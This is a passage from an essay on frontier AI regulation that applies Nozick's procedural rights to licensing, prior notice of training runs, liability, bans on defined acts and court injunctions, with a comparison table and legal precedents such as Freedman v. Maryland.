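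Punishment comes too late if a training run kills everyone, so people would need to know about the run beforehand. If Nozick's procedural right extends to AI, a government acting for them could require notice and evidence before the run began.

This would become an ordinary licence if officials could keep asking for more evidence forever. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court quickly and prove his case there. An AI law could prevent such delays in a similar way, by letting a training run begin after 30 days unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it.

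The table applies these ideas to several possible licences.

| Licence | Could Nozick allow it? |
|---|---|
| Officials may refuse any powerful model for any reason | No, since nobody has a right to forbid harmless acts |
| Officials must approve any developer that supplies specified safety evidence | Probably, if the evidence concerns a serious danger to others |
| Officials may refuse a particular run that they can show is very dangerous | Yes, with compensation for anyone it disadvantages |
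| Officials issue only ten licences, however safe the eleventh developer is | No, unless the developers agreed to the limit |
| Only citizens or favoured companies may apply | No, because the danger doesn't depend on who they are |

A driving licence is closest to the second row. It restrains a good driver who hasn't taken the test, but once he passes, officials can't refuse him a licence over his politics. A frontier AI licence could work like this only if someone devised a test that reliably distinguished safe models from dangerous ones.

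### Liability, bans and court orders

Hanson prefers liability to licences. Liability gives officials no power over which models people build, but it can't deter a company from risking a disaster far larger than it could pay for.

A ban on defined acts would deal with some of these cases. A legislature might make it a crime to release a model that gives an untrained person working instructions for making smallpox. Everyone would know the rule in advance, it would apply equally to all companies, and a court would decide whether someone had broken it. If a rule like this had covered cyberattacks in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to say which forbidden ability Fable 5 had, and Anthropic could have asked why GPT-5.5 was still on sale.

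A ban can be as burdensome as a licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules about how people use AI can be as onerous as rules about models, and often more so. A ban on "unsafe" AI would leave officials as much discretion as a licence, because somebody would have to decide what "unsafe" meant. Legislators could write a definition into the law, but it would cover only the dangers they had already thought of.

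Court orders are more flexible. In English and American law, a landowner who can show that his neighbour's digging is about to bring down his house can ask a judge to stop the work. The same procedure could stop a training run whose danger no legislator had foreseen, and the people who wanted to stop it would have to present evidence to a judge independent of them. But a judge can't stop a run that nobody outside the company knows about, so developers would still have to disclose their most dangerous plans before carrying them out.
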